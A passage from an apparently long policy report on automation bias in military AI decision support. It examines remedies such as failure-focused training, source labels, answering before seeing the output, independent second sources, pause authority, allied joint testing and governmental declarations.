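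The officers could then discuss the warning and make a joint decision. Comparing that decision with their private estimates would show whether the group had followed the evidence or the ally that owned the system. Researchers would need to compare officers of similar rank and experience, since a British analyst and an American general might disagree for reasons unrelated to nationality. They would also need to repeat the study with Australian, Japanese and South Korean forces, which don't share NATO's command structure and may face different pressure to defer.

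## What helps operators and allies rely on AI appropriately?

Operators rely on AI more appropriately when they can discover that an output is wrong, for example through a second sensor or a record of the system's past failures. Telling them to be careful probably helps less, and showing them more of the AI's reasoning can make their reliance less appropriate. Nobody has tested these remedies in a real crisis, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, accident inquiries and civilian life.

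### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis can do much the same things. Either system can leave identification to the crew, identify aircraft itself, recommend targets, or fire automatically unless somebody stops it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues describe how differently the two services used them:

| | Army (Patriot) | Navy (Aegis) |
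|---|---|---|
| **Normal practice** | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help to identify each aircraft, even when the system is in an autonomous mode |
| **Training** | Critics said it favoured "rote drills" over judgment | A 1991 manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty |
| **Best-known failure** | Two coalition aircraft shot down in 2003 | An Iranian airliner shot down in 1988 |

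In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a mode that required a person to confirm each shot, and a soldier confirmed the wrong one. Requiring human approval does little good if operators have learned to approve shots by default.

The Army's head of air defence artillery asked the Army Research Laboratory to examine the shootdowns because he was worried about the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, by the Army psychologist John Hawley, blames "a complex mix of human and machine failures".

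The comparison is good evidence that an organisation shapes how its people use a machine, but weaker evidence that the Navy's way is safer. The two services faced different threats, and nobody has counted how often their crews accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones. The Navy manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes incident, so it can't show how that crew had trained. Its advice for a crew that is short of time and gets no correct identification signal is to "assume that the contact is an enemy", which is close to what the Patriot crew did with the Tornado. Involving several sailors didn't save the airliner, because they passed along one another's mistakes.

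*Machine Failing* puts more weight on how the military buys software. It argues that one Patriot malfunction came from a disconnect between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its code, and that a better Army culture could not have prevented it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American AI policy group ARI, goes further, arguing that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service. ARI therefore wants the government to certify systems before it awards a contract.

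Certification could reveal where a system fails while there is still time to correct it. But "largely fixed" seems too strong, because two services ran such similar systems so differently. A certificate also describes only the tested version, and AI models change often.

### Training on known failures

Training should teach operators when to doubt a system, which is more useful than a general warning that it makes mistakes. An analyst who knows that an algorithm performs poorly in certain weather can check its outputs more closely in those conditions and trust it more in others.

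Experience alone is a poor way to learn to recognize an AI system's mistakes. If a system errs once in 200 outputs, about 61 percent of operators will not have seen a mistake after 100 outputs, and so won't know what one looks like. Trainers can make up for this by planting mistakes, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans.

Kahn and colleagues use Tesla's driver-assistance software to show what happens without such training. Drivers may learn about a new feature from written notes that come with a software update, and they take no exam. US regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes to which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently contributed. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and sent another update with more alerts and another written summary that drivers could ignore. Regulators opened a new investigation four months later.

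A military could easily make the same mistake by changing the model inside a platform like Maven and sending users a page of notes. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards, with requalification where the technology requires it. They also cite a study in which drivers who had first used a capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems that might be worse. This could be a problem for NATO, whose version of Maven can run models from several companies through the same interface.

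There is little direct evidence that this kind of training reduces errors among military operators. The West Point experiment doesn't provide any, because the cadets had learned about AI in general and not about the weaknesses of the particular adviser they were using. Training can also make operators too distrustful. If 30 of every 100 outputs in a course are wrong, but only 2 in 100 are wrong in service, graduates may reject many good outputs unless their instructors tell them the real rate. Courses also can't cover a failure that only the adversary has discovered.

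### Showing sources and uncertainty

A display could show where an output came from, how old the evidence is and how often similar outputs have been right. The first two items are easy to add and might have mattered in 2026. The commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship might have looked at the intelligence sooner if a label on the report had shown that a chatbot produced its main finding. At Minab, a prominent date on the record might have prompted someone to look for a newer image, although officials had reportedly ignored explicit warnings about old intelligence.

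An error rate is harder to supply because somebody has to measure it first. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that, apart from those based on physics, few models of tactics or operations have ever been adequately validated. Measurements also apply only to conditions like those of the test. A model trained to find flooded buildings in images of Houston won't necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. A displayed figure of "90 percent" that is accurate in Houston may be badly wrong there.

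Probasco and colleagues worry most about all-purpose assistants built on language models, because nobody can test every task users will think of and a conversational interface encourages people to treat the software like a human companion. They recommend restricting these assistants to a defined set of tasks.

Even accurate labels can go unread if there are too many. Hurried people look at less information, so a crew with a minute to decide may not read a source label on each of 50 items. Highlighting only the exceptions, such as a record that nobody has reviewed for years, may work better.

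### Why explanations can backfire

Explanations help when they point to something the operator can check. If a system labels an aircraft hostile "because it is descending", a sailor can check its altitude. If the reason given is that the aircraft's "behaviour matches an attack profile", the sailor has nothing to check, but the label now seems better supported. Language models add to the problem because they can make up fluent reasons.

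An explanation can even improve accuracy while making the consequences worse. Suppose an AI proposes 100 strikes, of which 90 are sound, and explanations make officers more willing to approve both kinds:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound strikes approved** | 72 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| **Unsound strikes approved** | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| **Correct decisions** | 78% | 85% |

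The officers now make more correct decisions, but their extra strikes do more harm than good if, as in the earlier missile launcher example, an unsound strike does nine times as much harm as a sound one does good. The nine extra sound strikes would add 9 units of good, and the two extra unsound ones would add 18 units of harm.

In the Israeli experiment, explanations made soldiers less averse to AI recommendations. Whether that is an improvement depends on which recommendations they then accepted. A useful test of explanations would therefore report separately how often people accept right and wrong recommendations.

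### Judging before seeing the output

If operators record their own view before seeing the AI's answer, that answer can't anchor their initial judgment. The best evidence that this helps is an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, in which people under time pressure followed fewer bad recommendations when they had answered first. However, the participants were treating imaginary aliens, not making military decisions. We can't tell from the military aircraft experiments whether answering first helps, because every participant did so, leaving no comparison group.

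Answering before seeing the AI's answer took those participants about 14 seconds longer, almost a fifth of the 72 seconds per decision that the Army's targeting goal would allow. A staff could use this step only for the gravest decisions and a random sample of the rest. The sample would also show how far each analyst moves towards the AI's answer, which combat records usually don't show.

With this method, operators who commit to a wrong first answer may defend it against a correct output, especially if they have little time to revise it. The method also doesn't work for large volumes of data, because nobody can look through a thousand satellite images before the software does. Armed forces bought the software for that reason.

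Another way to get an independent judgment is to show the AI's output to only one of two analysts. The commander has to hear from both before they confer, because otherwise the more senior analyst may decide the answer for both.

### A second source that is really separate

In the earlier example of a warning system, one alarm meant about a 1 percent chance of a real attack, and a second alarm from an independent system raised it to 91 percent. Very little overlap between the systems is enough to spoil this:

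| Share of the first system's false alarms that also mislead the second | Chance of a real attack after both alarms |
|---|---|
| **None, beyond coincidence** | 91% |
| **1 in 100** | 47% |
| **1 in 10** | 9% |

Two warning systems can give false alarms for the same reason, such as sunlight on clouds seen by two satellites of the same design. If even one false alarm in ten has a shared cause, a second alarm is far weaker evidence of an attack than it would be if the systems were independent. An operator who assumes they are independent would think an attack almost certain when it is still unlikely.

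Before a crisis, engineers should trace what the sources have in common, including sensors, maps, training data and suppliers. The people involved can also think alike. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) warn of an "algorithmic monoculture", in which reliance on the same models reduces the differences in thinking that let people notice what the models miss. An analyst who has spent a year reading one model's summaries may therefore be a less independent check, even if they work in a separate part of the organisation.

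An amendment submitted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) proposed testing the effects and risks of using redundant AI models. Such tests should measure how often the models fail on the same cases, because two models that are each right 95 percent of the time may provide a strong check on each other or none at all.

A separate source may still not help operators, because its information may arrive too late or a good decoy may fool both a camera and a radar. Operators also need a plan for when the two sources disagree, since a disagreement shows only that at least one of them is wrong.

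### Clear authority to pause

Patriot and Aegis both let a person halt an automatic engagement, but operators also need to know who may call a pause, on what grounds and for how long. A warning centre's orders might let any watch officer hold an AI warning for three minutes to check radar, while troops take shelter and nobody launches anything.

Under the earlier rule for when waiting is worthwhile, a pause has value only if someone uses it for a check that could catch the error. Kahn and colleagues recall that the UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters because of a faulty accounting system. Its managers kept believing the system even though they had years to check it and plenty of contrary evidence.

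Software could trigger some pauses itself. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* proposes that Australia build in points at which a system defers to human review before anyone acts on its recommendation. If the system triggers review only when its confidence is low, it will miss wrong recommendations to which it assigns high confidence. A trigger based on consequences, such as any recommendation to fire on a nuclear power's forces, avoids that weakness.

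An adversary who learns of the rule might try to provoke pauses during a real attack. The more ordinary danger is that nobody uses the authority to pause. An officer who delays a true warning can expect blame, so commanders would have to promise in advance not to punish a reasonable pause, and keep that promise even after a pause turns out badly.

### Testing together

Allies need some of the same things as individual operators, but another government holds the evidence they need. CSET opens the recommendations of its coalition study by calling for building and calibrating confidence in AI decision-support systems. These two goals can conflict. An ally that sees how often a system fails may trust it less, which is a success if the ally had trusted it too much.

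Joint testing is the most direct way to calibrate trust between allies. In *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, Stanley-Lockman (2021) found that testing and evaluation were important but under-represented in allied work on military AI. She argued that the United States could use its existing science agreements and exercises for joint testing. But those arrangements covered Indo-Pacific allies poorly, and these allies lack a shared headquarters like NATO's.

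The Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, which included Canadian and British operators, shows that such work is practical. ExecutiveGov reports that keeping the experiment unclassified made it easier for allies to take part. But an unclassified test may reveal little about how a tool performs on secret data from real sensors.

Pooling test results would help allies collect enough trials to show that a system rarely errs. To be 95 percent confident that a system errs less than 1 percent of the time, a tester needs about 300 outputs in a row without a mistake. Few small countries could run that many realistic trials, but ten allies could run 30 each. The pooled error rate would be an average across ten places, so it could hide a serious weakness in one of them.

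A shared test record should therefore list results separately for each task, terrain and model version, and distinguish false alarms from missed targets. In Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), an official named Lynch similarly asks for common documentation for AI models, because allies who receive AI-processed data need to know "whose model produced it, on what training data".

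Governments have a serious reason not to share a list of a system's failures, since an adversary could use it to fool the system. They could instead share error rates without the images that caused the errors, or let allied testers run their own cases and take away only the scores. The second option gives an ally more reason to believe the results, because the system's owner didn't choose the cases.

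### Stating confidence in the same way

Allies already use slightly different scales for intelligence assessments. American standards define "likely" as 55 to 80 percent, while the British scale uses it for 55 to 75 percent and begins "highly likely" at 80. An estimate of 78 percent is therefore "likely" on the American scale but falls between two terms on the British one. AI scores add to the confusion, because a model's "0.9" may not be a probability until someone has checked it against real outcomes.

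In *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, Warner and Romansky (2026) call for a shared vocabulary for military AI across services, agencies and countries. It would help if warnings separately reported the estimated chance of an attack, the record behind that estimate and the evidence used. A 78 percent estimate based on 500 similar cases deserves more weight than the same figure from a model with no data on actual attacks.

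Agreed terms would stop allies from quarrelling over a misunderstanding, but the three allies in the earlier example could still give the AI report different weight. Lynch also asks which level of confidence is good enough to act on in a given context, and the answer differs for each government.

### Exercises in which the system fails

Exercise planners could give a multinational staff a false AI output and record who notices, how long it takes and whether the objection reaches the commander. The test would reveal the most if only one junior officer from a small country had the contrary evidence. If that officer spots the error but says nothing, or speaks up and is ignored, the alliance has found a problem that software testing would not reveal.

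The closest practical example of this is the false treaty claim that the Latvian attaché caught in the George Mason game, though nobody planted it. NATO has already used Maven to automate an exercise script, so it could probably plant errors with little extra work.

Exercise planners should include true outputs that look strange as well as false ones that look plausible, because otherwise participants can succeed by rejecting everything. Participants will also be more suspicious than usual if they expect a trick, so a few planted errors spread over months of routine exercises would show their usual behavior better than one exercise announced as a test of AI failure. Staff must have a reliable way to withdraw a planted warning before somebody mistakes it for a real one.

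### Declaring national limits in advance

Oktenli proposes that each country declare its limits on force to the shared system, and that allies rehearse their disagreements in exercises. Without rehearsal, a government might discover in a crisis that its declared limit blocks an ally's self-defence, or that the software has misread the limit.

Governments could make similar declarations about AI warnings. One might state that it will put forces on alert after a single AI report but mobilise only after confirmation from a source that doesn't rely on the same data. Its allies would then already know what evidence to look for when a warning arrived.

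*Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists, recommends that Australia publish short principles on its use of AI in decision support to signal restraint. It also recommends that the military meet standards for shared data before it uses higher-risk AI, because fragmented data makes outputs inconsistent between units and harder to verify in joint operations.

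Publishing a limit may reassure a rival, but a detailed one also shows the rival how to exploit it. Allies might therefore share exact thresholds only with each other. Limits declared in peacetime also may not last, because a government under threat may relax or tighten them within hours.

### What governments have promised

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It says states should reduce the risk of automation bias by training the people who use or approve military AI to understand what a system can and can't do. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by late 2024. Their endorsement is a political commitment that is not legally binding, and the declaration has no inspectors to check whether governments provide the training.

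Some of its supporters tried to put the promises into practice. According to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), Canada and Portugal agreed to lead a working group on training and on "transparent and auditable" documentation, while Austria took on legal reviews and oversight by senior officials. These topics are sensible, but a working group can only make recommendations.

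UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. They mostly don't cover software that advises a person. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles, which state that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons but don't mention automation bias. The negotiators work by consensus, and any treaty they produced would bind only the states that joined it.

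American policy has the same gap, since the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, does not cover decision-support systems. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that these systems have escaped scrutiny because officials wrongly presume that software that only advises leaves human judgment intact.

NATO's six AI principles include "bias mitigation", but this refers to unintended bias in AI applications and their data, not to users who believe an output too readily. The governability principle is more relevant because it calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are political commitments and are not legally binding.

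The closest binding rule predates all of these documents and doesn't mention AI. Under the law of armed conflict, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. A commander who had time to check can't meet that duty by citing a confidence score. But people can disagree about what is feasible under a deadline, and the rule covers attacks, not decisions to believe a warning or mobilise an alliance.
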